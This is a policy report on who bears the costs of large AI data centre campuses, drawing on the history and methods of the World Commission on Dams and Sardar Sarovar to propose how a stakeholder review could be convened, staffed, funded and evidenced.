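# Who bears the costs of large AI projects: applying the review method of the World Commission on Dams

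## The dispute over large dams and the growth of large AI projects

The World Commission on Dams was an independent body of twelve people that worked from May 1998 to November 2000. It reviewed what large dams had achieved and who had borne their costs, questions that governments, engineers and villagers had fought over for decades. Its members included both dam builders and people who had spent years trying to stop dams. A similar fight has now started over data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), some of which draw more electricity than a large city. A review whose members come from the opposing sides, like the Commission's, is one possible way to settle who bears the costs of those data centres. Whether this method fits depends on what the dams dispute was about and how closely a data centre resembles a dam.

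### What large dams were for

Engineers count a dam as large if it rises at least 15 metres from its foundation, or if it is 5 to 15 metres high and holds back more than 3 million cubic metres of water. The world had about 5,000 large dams in 1949 and more than 45,000 in 140 countries by 2000, according to the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000). Construction peaked in the early 1970s, when nearly 5,000 were built in about five years. China had about 22,000 by 2000, up from 22 before 1949.

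About half of these dams mainly irrigate farmland. Others generate electricity, supply water to cities or control floods, and roughly a third serve more than one purpose. At the end of the century, hydropower provided 19% of the world's electricity, and irrigation from dams accounted for at most 12–16% of its food. The dams cost at least $2 trillion. Most of the later spending was in developing countries, where the state paid about four-fifths of it.

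The construction of large dams also displaced some 40 to 80 million people, many of whom received poor compensation or none. The range is wide partly because records are bad, and estimates for India alone run from 16 million to 38 million.

Roads and cities also displace people, but the Commission gave several reasons why dams became such a target. Governments justify a dam by its benefits to a region or nation, while the people living in the valley bear the flooding. A reservoir usually covers good farmland, so families lose their income as well as their homes, and the good land nearby is already occupied. Dams are also hard to undo. From the 1970s through the 1990s, environmental and human rights groups in rich countries joined forces with associations of displaced people in poorer ones. The World Bank was the easiest target for them to reach, and it was often the first and largest single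 lender for a big dam.

### Sardar Sarovar

The best-known of these fights was over Sardar Sarovar, a dam on the Narmada River in western India. Engineers planned for the dam and its canals to irrigate 1.87 million hectares in the state of Gujarat, bring drinking water to about 30 million people in drought-prone districts and feed two power stations with a combined capacity of 1,450 megawatts. The World Bank approved a $450 million loan in 1985. None of that money went to resettling people, according to the World Bank's *Project Completion Report (Sardar Sarovar)* (1995), and the Bank's board approved the project before India's environment ministry had given its forest clearance.

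People in the valley organised protests, led by the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), which Medha Patkar helped found. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's anniversary history, activists burned an effigy of the agreement between India and the Bank in September 1989. Many villagers vowed to drown in their homes rather than leave. In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, gave way and asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, to lead an independent review. It was the first outside review of any project the Bank had funded.

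Morse and his deputy, the Canadian human rights expert Thomas Berger, spent about ten months and $945,000 of the Bank's money on the review. They hired their own consultants and held meetings in dozens of villages. They presented their findings in June 1992, and these appear in the World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), a staff memorandum with the press releases attached. They found that the project would affect at least 240,000 people: 100,000 whose villages the reservoir would submerge, and 140,000 along the canal, for whom nobody had made any resettlement plan when the Bank approved the loan. Officials were running the environmental studies during construction, which left little chance that a bad result could change the project.

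At the press conference a reporter asked why anyone should worry so much about 100,000 people when 40 million would benefit. Berger replied that international human rights standards entitle displaced people to regain their former standard of living. That exchange contains much of the dispute over dams. The benefit to 40 million people easily outweighs the harm to 100,000 if all gains and losses go into one sum, but it doesn't settle what the displaced are owed if they have a right to recover what they lost.

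Morse urged the Bank to "take a step back" and recommended a halt to construction until the missing studies were done, but he did not ask the Bank to stop paying. The Bank's managers preferred a list of measurable targets, and in October 1992 its board agreed to go on lending if India met them by 31 March 1993. Two days before the deadline, India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million. Although India formally requested the cancellation, accounts usually call it the Bank's withdrawal, and Wade (2011), in *Muddy waters*, describes it as the first time the Bank ended an agreement over environmental or resettlement problems.

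India then finished the dam with its own money. The Supreme Court stopped construction in 1995 and let it resume in 2000, according to PBS's *The Damned* (2003), and Prime Minister Narendra Modi dedicated the completed dam only in September 2017. The official announcement, PMINDIA's *PM to dedicate Sardar Sarovar Dam to the nation* (2017), promised irrigation for about a million farmers and drinking water for up to 40 million people. Outlook India's *When World Bank Refused To Fund For The Dam* reports that Modi told the crowd India had finished the job "with or without the World Bank".

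The campaign changed the World Bank more than it changed the dam. In 1993 the Bank set up its Inspection Panel, to which people can complain if a Bank project harms them. The Bank also credits the long dispute with gains in resettlement policy, including land in exchange for land and the treatment of adult sons as separate families. The dispute also led to a better count of the people affected. When the Bank approved the project in 1985, it expected the dam to affect 67,340 people. Ten years later the figure was 131,245, which the Bank attributed partly to population growth and partly to better surveys. Neither figure includes the people along the canal. In July 2024 a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament, that 32,552 families had received resettlement or the package due to them. However, The Wire reported that an independent panel had found that resettlement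 colonies still lacked basic amenities. The panel also called for priority in water supply for the needy communities in Gujarat to whom planners had originally promised it.

### From the Narmada to the Commission

Pressure on the Bank continued after 1993. The following year, 326 activist groups and coalitions from 44 countries signed the Manibeli Declaration, which called on the Bank to stop funding large dams until there had been an independent review of all those it had funded. The Bank's own evaluators then reviewed 50 of them and concluded in 1996 that 90% had met the Bank's resettlement standards at the time of building, but 75% failed its newer ones. Campaigners attacked both the findings and the method. By then the dispute was causing delays and litigation that made dams more expensive and discouraged investment in other water projects too. In April 1997, supporters and critics of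 dams met in Gland, Switzerland, and to their own surprise agreed to create a commission.

The Commission's twelve members served as individuals under Kader Asmal, a South African minister who had himself authorised a large dam. They included Patkar and Göran Lindahl of the engineering company ABB. They concluded that dams had made an important contribution to human development, but in too many cases had done people unacceptable and often unnecessary harm. Large dams tended to run late and over budget. Irrigation dams typically fell short of their targets, while hydropower dams came closer. The Commission gave most weight to its finding that the people who bore the costs and risks, especially the poor, were often not the people who got the water and electricity. It recommended a place in the negotiations for everyone whose rights a project affects and everyone who bears its risks without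 having chosen them. Several dam-building governments rejected the report, but most planners of large dams have since had to respond to it.

### What a large AI project is

A large AI project is a data centre campus for training or running AI models, along with the power, water and land that serve it. Much of what outsiders know about these campuses comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), a database that the nonprofit research institute builds from satellite images and permits. A campus is a group of very large, plain buildings full of specialised chips, with cooling equipment and a heavy electricity supply, sometimes from its own generators. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* showed that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee, had a third building with a half-finished roof, cooling equipment for about 850 megawatts of computers, and turbines able to supply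 about 900 megawatts.

Analysts usually compare campuses by IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the campus that Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Plans for several sites go well beyond these operating capacities. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

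It is harder to say how many more are coming, because companies announce far more than they build. One rough public tally, Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), lists 55 American campuses of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more as of 31 August 2026. The list mixes working sites with proposals, and Keenable warns against reading the total as near-term demand. That warning looks right, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects all American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, far less than the 138.5 in the tally. Thirty gigawatts would still be about 5% of average power generation in the United States.

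Large AI projects are mostly privately funded. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the capital cost of that one campus at $35.8 billion, rising to $58 billion in early 2027. The world spent $32–46 billion a year on large dams in the 1990s, and prices have roughly doubled since, so in real terms $35.8 billion is about half a year of global dam building at that rate. The owner of the chips may share them with other companies, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Stock-market investors can also provide part of the funding for such sites, since some of Epoch AI's information on the expansion comes from an S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.

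To keep later calculations easy to follow, this report uses a hypothetical data centre with round numbers, called the *example campus*. It draws 500 megawatts at full load, which makes it about half the size of New Carlisle. It runs at 80% of full load, so it uses about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year (500 megawatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 million megawatt-hours). It holds $15 billion of computing equipment, employs 1,500 construction workers at the peak of building, and has 150 permanent staff.

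### How far the comparison goes

Saklani and Kapoor (2026) make the case for treating dams and data centres alike in *India's Data Center Boom Should Learn from its Dams*, published in September. Udisha Saklani is a geographer at King's College London, and Astha Kapoor co-founded the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bangalore. They start from Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, who in 1954 called large dams the "temples of modern India". Officials now speak of data centres in a similar way, as sources of investment and digital independence for the nation. In both cases the benefits spread widely, but the burden falls on the place where the project is built. Dams sent power and water to regions far from the flooded valleys. A data centre serves users anywhere and earns profits for investors, but it takes land and water and adds load to the grid in one place. Mumbai and Chennai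 hold about two-thirds of India's data centre capacity, and many Indian sites, existing or proposed, are in areas already short of water.

The parallel is in the pattern of gains and losses more than in their size. A data centre does not flood 245 villages, and a host community (the people who live near a project or share its water, grid or land) is more likely to face a higher bill or more noise than the loss of its homes. Saklani and Kapoor acknowledge that data centres take their resources "more quietly" and name three ways in which the analogy fails.

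One difference is finance. India's government paid for and built most of its dams, whereas private companies pay for data centres and the state contributes land, tax breaks and power. This is probably the most awkward of the three differences for anyone planning a review. The opponents of Sardar Sarovar won their first big concession from the World Bank, a public lender with written rules on resettlement, and Morse's main finding was that the Bank had broken those rules. A company that spends its own money may never have agreed to any such rules. Opponents can still put pressure on governments, which control permits, land and subsidies, but they have to do so before governments grant them.

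Dams and data centres also differ in who controls the output. Electricity from a dam entered a publicly regulated network, so a reviewer could at least ask whom it reached and at what price. The owner of a data centre decides privately who gets its computing capacity, and outsiders often can't tell whether any goes to local start-ups or public institutions. A reviewer can measure the costs on site but often can't establish who benefits, because that information is in the owner's customer records.

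The third limit is about protest, and the evidence for it is weaker. Saklani and Kapoor write that the movement against Sardar Sarovar eventually forced the authorities to recognise displaced people, while officials today more readily stifle opposition to data centres or brand it "anti-national". But recognition on the Narmada came slowly, and protesters there also met hostility. On the day Morse reported, Patricia Gossman of the human rights group AsiaWatch described beatings and intimidation of protesters, according to the World Bank memorandum. At the dam's opening in 2017, Modi was still blaming a "massive misinformation campaign". The dam's opponents had decades to win recognition for displaced people, whereas opponents of data centres have had a few years, and some in other countries have already called for moratoriums.

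After listing these differences, Saklani and Kapoor suggest that data centres have more in common with India's special economic zones, enclaves where the state uses land and tax concessions to attract private investors. This comparison offers little reassurance, because those zones set off some of the country's bloodiest protests.

AI campuses are built much faster than large dams, which may leave too little time for a dams-style review. A large dam took 5 to 10 years to build on average. Big AI campuses take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). A ten-month review like Morse's would take up most of the building time of the fastest campus, and a review as long as the Commission's two and a half years would finish after many campuses had opened. Even for a dam,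 the Morse review came too late, five years after construction had begun. Companies build AI campuses in stages, which helps a little, because a review that misses the first stage might still cover the next. Colossus 2, for example, should go from 946 to about 1,531 megawatts by early 2027.

The other difference is that a developer can go elsewhere. A dam needs a suitable river and valley, but a data centre mainly needs power, land and a good connection, which many places can offer. Indian states are already competing for data centres with subsidised land and tax incentives. A developer can also move only part of a project. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for its Memphis campus just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get approval faster. But thirty gigawatts would be around 90% of Britain's power generation, so a company can choose among American states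 far more easily than among countries. Competition between states is also evidence only that officials believe developers would leave, which is weaker than evidence that they would.

Because a data centre can usually be built elsewhere, a host community can reasonably ask about alternative sites. But this also weakens the community's bargaining position, since a town that asks for better terms may lose the campus to the next county unless that county asks for the same terms. That is a reason to review projects across a whole grid or country at once, as the Commission did for dams across the world, and to be wary of a review that looks at a single site.

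## Setting up the review: who convenes it, who sits on it and who pays for it

The Commission took thirteen months to set up, from a workshop in April 1997 to its first meeting in May 1998, and much of that time went to arguing over who should sit on it. A review of large AI projects would probably face the same argument, with less time to settle it. The fullest account of the set-up is *A Watershed in Global Governance* (2001), for which Dubash, Dupar and colleagues interviewed ten of the commissioners and followed the work as it happened.

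### The Gland workshop

The workshop began as a way to discuss the World Bank's disputed review of its own dams. Shortly before it, 49 groups from 21 countries wrote to the Bank's president asking for a new review by people independent of the Bank. The Bank had little hope of getting its fiercest critics to attend a meeting it hosted alone, so it asked the World Conservation Union (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, to host the meeting with it. IUCN set two conditions. The meeting had to be about how planners choose among ways of supplying water and energy, rather than how to build better dams, and the hosts had to invite everyone from the most radical activists to the most conservative companies.

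The World Bank and IUCN each brought in people the other couldn't. Activists came because they trusted IUCN, and companies came because the Bank underwrote much private investment in developing countries. Some companies also came because protests were delaying their projects and they wanted clearer ground rules.

Thirty-nine people met for two days in Gland, Switzerland. The facilitator, Anthony Dorcey, a Canadian academic, set aside the first morning for grievances and had each participant draw a name from a hat and introduce that person. The World Bank's evaluators admitted that their review had limits. The group then agreed that an independent commission should examine all large dams, including those the Bank had not funded.

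The commission would review how well large dams had served development and assess the alternatives to them. It would also draw up internationally acceptable criteria and guidelines for planning, building, running and decommissioning dams. This double mandate probably made the deal possible. The review gave campaigners the inquiry they had been demanding since the Manibeli Declaration, while the guidelines gave builders and lenders some prospect that a good project could go ahead without years of protest.

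The Gland participants did not settle who would choose the commissioners. They left that to a working group of six people from the Bank and five from IUCN, which was to draw on them for "advice and support". The working group took this to mean that it could decide after consulting them, while the campaigners thought they had a say in the decision.

### Choosing the twelve

The choice of Kader Asmal as chair went fairly smoothly. He reassured governments and companies because he had authorised a dam in the Lesotho highlands as South Africa's water minister. He had also spent years in exile as an anti-apartheid activist and professor of human rights. Campaigners were wary of the Lesotho decision but accepted him on the unwritten understanding that the vice-chair would be someone they trusted completely.

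The dispute over the other seats lasted from October 1997 to January 1998. Campaigners called the working group's first list of ten names "an insult" because it had several people from the dam industry and nobody who directly represented displaced communities. They threatened more than once to walk out, and the working group and Asmal threatened to go ahead without them. The organisers considered about 60 nominations. The working group admitted a few representatives of the opposing interests only after Asmal threatened to resign. This larger group met in Cape Town in late January, about three months behind schedule, and agreed on twelve people. The main change from the earlier lists was that Medha Patkar was added.

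Four of the twelve came from advocacy groups: Patkar, the Philippine indigenous activist Joji Cariño, Judy Henderson of Oxfam International, and Deborah Moore, a scientist at the American group Environmental Defense. Three came from organisations that built or ran dams: Göran Lindahl of ABB, Donald Blackmore, who managed Australia's largest river basin, and a former president of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), the dam engineers' professional association. The former president withdrew after one meeting, and another former ICOLD president, Jan Veltrop, replaced him. Three were serving officials: Asmal; the vice-chair, Lakshmi Chand Jain, who was India's High Commissioner to South Africa; and Shen Guoyi of China's water ministry. The other two were academics: the American anthropologist Thayer Scudder, who studied displaced people, and José Goldemberg, a Brazilian energy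 specialist who had once run a state power company.

### Why partisans, and why one report

Earlier global commissions had mostly consisted of eminent retired politicians and officials. Such a panel is easier to run, and nobody can accuse a member of working for one side. But the two sides in the dams dispute agreed on hardly anyone as neutral, and the people who had lost their homes had no reason to trust a retired minister. Brazil's movement of dam-affected people thought most of the commissioners favoured dams and nearly left the process. One of its activists said the movement stayed because Patkar was a member.

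Partisans also make an agreement more informative. Readers could have guessed that twelve moderates would agree that dams have harmed too many people. But if an engineer who spent a career building dams signs the same statement as a woman who went on hunger strike against one, the evidence probably convinced someone who did not want to believe it. Asmal made a similar point in his preface to the World Commission on Dams report, writing that the many single-author books on dams "say much but resolve little".

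Everyone knew whose views the twelve commissioners were there to put forward, but none was a formal delegate, who would have had to consult their organisation over every paragraph. Serving as individuals left the members free to change their minds, but they risked losing the support of the people who had backed them. The members from advocacy groups dealt with this risk by consulting their networks before each meeting. Even so, one anti-dam activist complained afterwards that some commissioners were less firmly opposed to dams than expected, and a World Bank official was disappointed that a member with a government background had signed the report at all.

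Asmal ran the meetings by "sufficient consensus", a principle he knew from the African National Congress. Members first settled whatever they could roughly agree on and left the hard questions for later, and no one member could veto the whole. He wanted it to become harder for members to walk out as they put more into the work. The principle also lowered the chance of a minority report, which critics could have used to dismiss the review as a replay of the old dispute. After nine meetings all the members signed one text. Patkar added a "Comment" arguing that the report did not go far enough into the wider pattern of development behind dams, and the commissioners wrote in their foreword that individual differences remained.

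### Was the membership tilted against dams?

The best-known critic of the Commission's membership is John Briscoe, a South African engineer who was the World Bank's senior water adviser and helped to design the Commission. Briscoe (2010), in *Overreach and Response*, calls the membership "heavily stacked with anti-dam activists". He had expected experienced professionals and politicians to balance the activists, but in his account the activists were veterans of campaigns against international lenders, and the moderates were "innocents" with no experience of such conflicts.

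The Commission's original membership only partly supports Briscoe's complaint. Four of the twelve members came from advocacy groups, and Indian water officials regarded a fifth, Jain, as anti-dam too. Scudder had criticized how governments resettled people, though he often worked as a consultant for the Bank. Counting him, critics held at most half of the seats. The balance had shifted by the end, because Shen resigned in early 2000 and Achim Steiner, the Commission's secretary-general, who had come from IUCN, became a full member. Briscoe had hoped that Steiner would be a moderating influence but later decided that he was not.

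Briscoe's case is stronger on the industry's seats. ABB was leaving the hydropower business while Lindahl sat on the Commission, and other companies stopped seeing him as their spokesman. He offered to give up his seat to someone else from the industry, but the Chair and the other commissioners thought it was too late to replace him. ABB's head of environment took his place at the final meeting. Veltrop worked harder than almost anyone, and his colleagues praised his willingness to listen, but ICOLD's members had argued in private about whether he was suitable.

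Dubash and colleagues reply that the industry was largely to blame for its own weak representation. Campaigners organised early and nominated people with wide support, but companies did not take the Commission seriously until late. One large utility sent someone to Gland and then took no part until near the end. This explains the weak representation but doesn't make it less of a problem. Some commissioners suggested that they would never have reached their recommendations if the first ICOLD nominee had stayed. If they were right, the consensus depended partly on having an engineer who was unusually open to the other side. Adversaries' signatures count for most when each signatory can bring a constituency along, and the campaigners could do this much more than the industry's representatives could.

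Briscoe also objects that the Commission tried to replace the authority of developing countries' governments, most of them elected, with the will of campaign groups accountable only to fellow advocates. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) called that period's proposals to give interest groups direct seats in international decision-making "corporatist". With such seats, someone has to decide, without an election, which interests count and who may speak for them.

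The usual reply is that the Commission could only advise and could not stop a dam, so it did not need the kind of mandate that a government needs. *Reflections on the WCD as a Mechanism of Global Governance* (Dubash, 2010) argues that bodies like the Commission are better at spreading norms than at making global rules, and that they are worth having because poor and powerless people have few other ways into the debate. Dubash and colleagues add that anti-dam groups joined on the understanding that governments would have a weak role, so a Commission with more officials would probably have had no campaigners. That seems right, although it does not show that the Commission made the better choice.

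### Staff, forum and funders

Some commissioners at first wanted each member to run a separate research programme. Asmal thought only joint work would be credible, so the Commission adopted a single programme, which required a substantial secretariat in Cape Town. The staff soon had more influence than administrators normally do, because they framed questions and often found consultants through their own contacts. Industry and campaigners therefore checked the list of staff as closely as the list of members. Three of the ten senior advisers had worked for IUCN, which worried the industry, and campaigners objected that none had worked directly with displaced people. Women held five of the original twelve seats on the Commission but only two of the ten senior posts.

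The organisers divided the advisory forum's 68 organisations into ten categories. Affected peoples' groups had about 10% of the places, separate from other non-governmental organisations (19%). The common three-way split into government, business and civil society would have put a displaced farmer in the same category as a large environmental charity. Private firms (10%), utilities (7%) and river basin authorities (6%) also had their own categories, and government agencies had only 8% of the places.

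The forum met twice during the Commission's work and once afterwards. Members commented on studies but never saw the draft report, and the staff dropped a planned summary of the evidence for lack of time. The World Bank and the dam industry later complained that they had missed the chance to check the evidence. Dubash and colleagues think the commissioners were right to keep the draft private, since publishing it could have restarted the old fight among people who had not spent two years learning to work together. But a summary of the evidence would have been much safer to share, and critics could easily complain that it was missing.

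The budget was just under $10 million. The World Commission on Dams counted 53 public, private and civil society organisations that had pledged money. Governments and multilateral agencies paid 88% of the total and industry about a tenth. The commission's policy was to take no money with conditions, but it did not apply this strictly. The British aid department wanted its money to support British input, so the staff showed in the accounts that it had paid for British employees. The Inter-American Development Bank, which managed a Norwegian grant for a survey of dams, picked the consulting firm and added questions of its own. Some organisations believed that their invitation to the forum was linked to a request for money. Dubash and colleagues found no sign that any of this changed the results, and the funding caused no public dispute even though opponents were watching almost everything else.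 Uncertainty about whether the money would come probably did more harm, because it slowed the early work.

### What an AI review would have to decide

**Convener.** The Gland meeting worked because its two conveners had ties to different sides of the dispute and because those sides were deadlocked. No lender has as much influence over AI companies as the World Bank had over dam builders, but the companies need permission to connect to the grid, so an energy regulator is probably the best substitute for the Bank. The other convener should be an organization that host communities trust, such as a consumer advocate's office or a conservation group with local members. Companies will still come only if they would lose something by staying away. A developer who can move to the next county has little reason to negotiate for a year, so the best place to start is where opposition or a shortage of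 grid capacity is already delaying projects.

**Mandate.** The Commission's two tasks would suit this review well. The reviewers would establish what existing campuses have delivered and who has paid, and then write criteria for new ones. IUCN's first condition matters here too, because if the only question is how to build better data centres, the reviewers can't ask whether a different site, a smaller campus or one that cuts its power use at peak times would meet the need. The mandate should probably leave out most disputes about AI itself, such as copyright or model safety, because each extra subject brings in groups that would want one of the roughly twelve seats.

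Dubash and colleagues suggest that future organisers allocate seats using the Commission's own test of whose rights a project affects and who bears its risks, by choice or not. The table applies that test to twelve seats.

| Seat | Stake in the project | Who could nominate |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | None in any campus | All the groups below, jointly |
| Electric utility | Builds lines and plants, and earns money on them | Utilities in the region |
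| Cloud or data centre company | Chooses the site and takes a commercial risk | Companies with campuses |
| AI laboratory | Uses the computers and drives demand | AI companies |
| Ratepayers (the customers whose bills cover a utility's costs) | May pay for a grid built for someone else | Consumer advocates |
| Farmers | Share the water supply and compete for land | Irrigation and farm associations |
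| Indigenous peoples | May hold rights to the land or water | Their own governing bodies |
| Workers | Gain jobs and bear the hazards of the work | Trade unions |
| Residents near a campus | Live with noise, traffic and fumes | Residents' groups at operating sites |
| Energy regulator | Decides how to divide grid costs | Regulators in the region |
| Local official | Grants permits and tax breaks | Counties or cities with campuses |
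| Independent scholar | None in any campus | All the groups, jointly |

Five of these seats go to people who mostly bear costs they didn't choose, about the same share that critics of dams had on the original Commission. A company could fairly call this a tilt. But the sides are less clear than they were over dams. Construction unions often want a campus built, and a utility may side with the developer on one question and with its existing customers on another.

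In 1997, dam opponents were well connected, unlike the companies, but in an AI review the companies would be the better organised side. They are few, rich and used to lobbying. Ratepayers number in the millions and may each lose only a few dollars a month, so hardly any of them have a reason to attend a meeting. A review that waits for nominations will get strong company members and weak ratepayer members. The organisers would have to help the scattered groups choose a representative.

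Two rules would help prevent a repeat of the trouble with the industry's seats. Each member should have a named alternate from the start, who reads the same papers and can step in if a company leaves the business or a member loses the group's trust. "Sufficient consensus" should also be defined before work starts, for example as signatures from at least two of the three members from utilities and companies and at least four of the five who represent cost-bearers. This would let either side block the report, which raises the risk of a weak report or none, but it would also make the signatures better evidence of agreement.

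At today's prices, a review on the Commission's scale would cost around $20 million. A one-off fee of $1,000 per megawatt would raise that much from 20 gigawatts of American AI data centres, the low end of Epoch AI's forecast. The example campus would pay $500,000, or about 0.003% of the price of its computing equipment. A compulsory fee collected by a regulator is safer than donations, because a company can't withhold it when the findings go against it. But it requires legal authority, which a global commission would not have.

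Some of the money should pay members for their time. Dorcey advised that every commissioner should be able to give at least 40 days a year, and a farmer, unlike a salaried executive, would lose income on those days.

The World Commission on Dams took about 3.6 years from the Gland workshop to its final report, as long as the slowest big AI campuses take to build. The set-up is the easiest stage to shorten, since the Commission's long dispute over members came largely from a vague sentence about who had authority. Four months might be enough for this stage if the convener publishes the seats, the nominating groups and a deadline before inviting anyone. The review itself could then take twelve months, with early findings after six so that regulators can use them for campuses that are about to expand. These times are guesses, and a review that has to gather new evidence from reluctant companies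 might well need longer.

### Four possible formats

The United Nations already has two bodies on AI, and using them would avoid setting up a new one, though neither can regulate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. They write one summary report a year from existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may not cover military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested groups, including companies and campaigners.

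Both are now working. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, and its members chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Panel finished a first report in three months and presented it when the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has seven parts, one on economic implications and another that includes environmental ones. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs have to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities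 in time for a UN review that September. At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue both bodies' mandates.

The Panel can write shorter briefs on subjects of its choice and consult outside experts, so its present mandate seems to cover a brief on the power, water and land that data centres use. Such a brief would be useful, especially to countries that can't afford their own studies. But the Panel is a poor substitute for a commission. The Secretary-General picked its members for their expertise, not to represent groups such as ratepayers or farmers, and they can't recommend who should pay. They also work from published research, while much of the evidence on individual campuses is in contracts and meter readings that companies have not published.

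Adding partisans to the Panel would probably harm it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a body needs both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and can lose its authority if it fails to balance them. The Dialogue admits interested groups, and in July the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) called on it to support AI development that respects the planet's limits. But none of the seven topics that the UN General Assembly listed for the Dialogue mentions energy, water or land, and two days a year is too short to examine a single campus properly.

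A new global commission would be the closest copy of the Commission. It could look at the whole industry at once, so companies could not escape its findings by moving to another country, and it could hear from places with few researchers or lawyers. But it would take time and has no obvious funder. It could only spread norms, as Dubash says of the Commission, because electricity charges, water rights and building permits are national or local matters. The United States, which has the largest AI companies, might not welcome even that. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against and called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A commission would be harder for it to accept because, unlike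 the Panel, it could make recommendations.

A citizens' assembly is another answer to Briscoe's complaint about unelected campaigners. Organisers choose ordinary residents by lottery, adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region, and pay them to hear evidence and make recommendations over several weekends. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 such members and a Supreme Court judge in the chair. It recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum in May 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

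A lottery is hard to rig and suits a large, scattered group like ratepayers, but it works badly for the worst-affected people because there are so few of them. Suppose the example campus stands in a county of 10,000 people in a state of 5 million. An assembly of 100 people drawn purely by chance from the state would include nobody from that county about 82% of the time. Organisers can reserve places for the county, but then they again have to decide who counts as affected. The companies and utilities that would have to change what they do also don't sign an assembly's recommendations. An assembly is probably best for a narrow question of fairness where the facts are already clear, such as how much of a new power line households should pay for.

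The remaining format is a national or state commission. It is the only one of the four that could readily have legal powers over the matters in dispute, because the government that appoints it also sets electricity charges, grants permits and could give the commissioners power to demand documents. It could also collect the fee and finish within a year or so. The danger is that the government may already have promised the developer a tax break. Letting each group nominate its own member would help, as it did in 1998, and so would asking all the groups to approve the chair.

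Its other weakness is that a developer can avoid the review by moving to another state. In much of the United States one grid serves several states, and their regulators could convene a single commission with one set of members and one fee. A campus that moved to another of those states would still face the same review, unless it left the grid altogether.

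## Gathering evidence that both sides will accept

Once the members of a review have agreed to sit together, they need evidence that neither side can dismiss. The World Commission on Dams found little such evidence when it started. Owners and lenders had rarely gone back to check finished dams, and campaigners had already rejected the World Bank's review of its own dams. The Commission therefore had to produce most of its evidence itself.

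### The research programme

The core of the programme was eight case studies: Grand Coulee in the United States, Tarbela in Pakistan, Aslantas in Turkey, Kariba on the border of Zambia and Zimbabwe, Tucurui in Brazil, Pak Mun in Thailand, and the dams of Norway's Glomma and Laagen basin and South Africa's Orange River. Every team answered the same six questions. How did the actual benefits, costs and impacts compare with those the planners had projected? What was unexpected? Who gained and who lost? How did officials reach their decisions? Did the project follow the rules of its day? How would people judge the project now?

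Case studies of eight dams can help explain why a project went wrong, but they can't show how common the problem is. So the Commission also surveyed 125 dams in 52 countries to check whether the case studies were typical. Staff sent any contested set of survey figures, and some sets picked at random, to be checked by people who neither owned nor ran the dam. This inexpensive precaution was probably one of the most useful, because much of the data about any dam comes from its owner.

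India and China have so many dams that the Commission wrote a study of each country as a whole. Seventeen thematic reviews covered subjects common to many projects, such as displacement, finance, ecosystems and the alternatives to dams. Outside experts wrote more than 100 papers for these reviews, and other experts checked the papers.

The Commission also held four regional consultations, in Colombo, São Paulo, Cairo and Hanoi, which 1,400 people from 59 countries attended. It received 947 submissions from more than 80 countries and listed them all in an online database. Some of this evidence would never have appeared in a dam owner's files. In São Paulo, a man said he had asked the authorities where they wanted his family to move, and had seen his wife and children shot dead in reply. The open invitation also made the findings easier to defend, because critics who later said the Commission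 had ignored their evidence had had two years to submit it.

### Judging dams by their promoters' targets

Supporters and opponents of dams disagreed about what made a dam good, and no amount of data would have settled that. The World Commission on Dams therefore judged each dam first against the targets that its promoters had set and that had won it government approval and funding. An engineer could hardly call that standard unfair, and an opponent of dams could accept it without conceding that the targets were worth having.

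The rule has two obvious weaknesses. It favours a promoter who promised little over one who promised a lot and delivered most of it, and it misses any harm the plan left out, including much of what happened to people living downstream. The Commission dealt with the second weakness by reviewing each dam again with hindsight and adding effects for which the planners had set no target, such as harm to indigenous peoples. It could do less about the first, although comparing a dam with the alternatives helps, since a dam that meets a modest target may still be worse than a gas plant.

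| Target | Dams with data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 81 | 56% over budget on average; about a quarter cost less than planned |
| Completion date | 99 | Half on time; about 30% one or two years late; four more than ten years late |
| Land that the canals can irrigate | 52 | Almost half fell short |
| Electricity | 63 | Over half fell short; about a fifth produced less than 75% of plan |
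| Water for towns and industry | 29 | About 70% fell short; a quarter delivered less than half |

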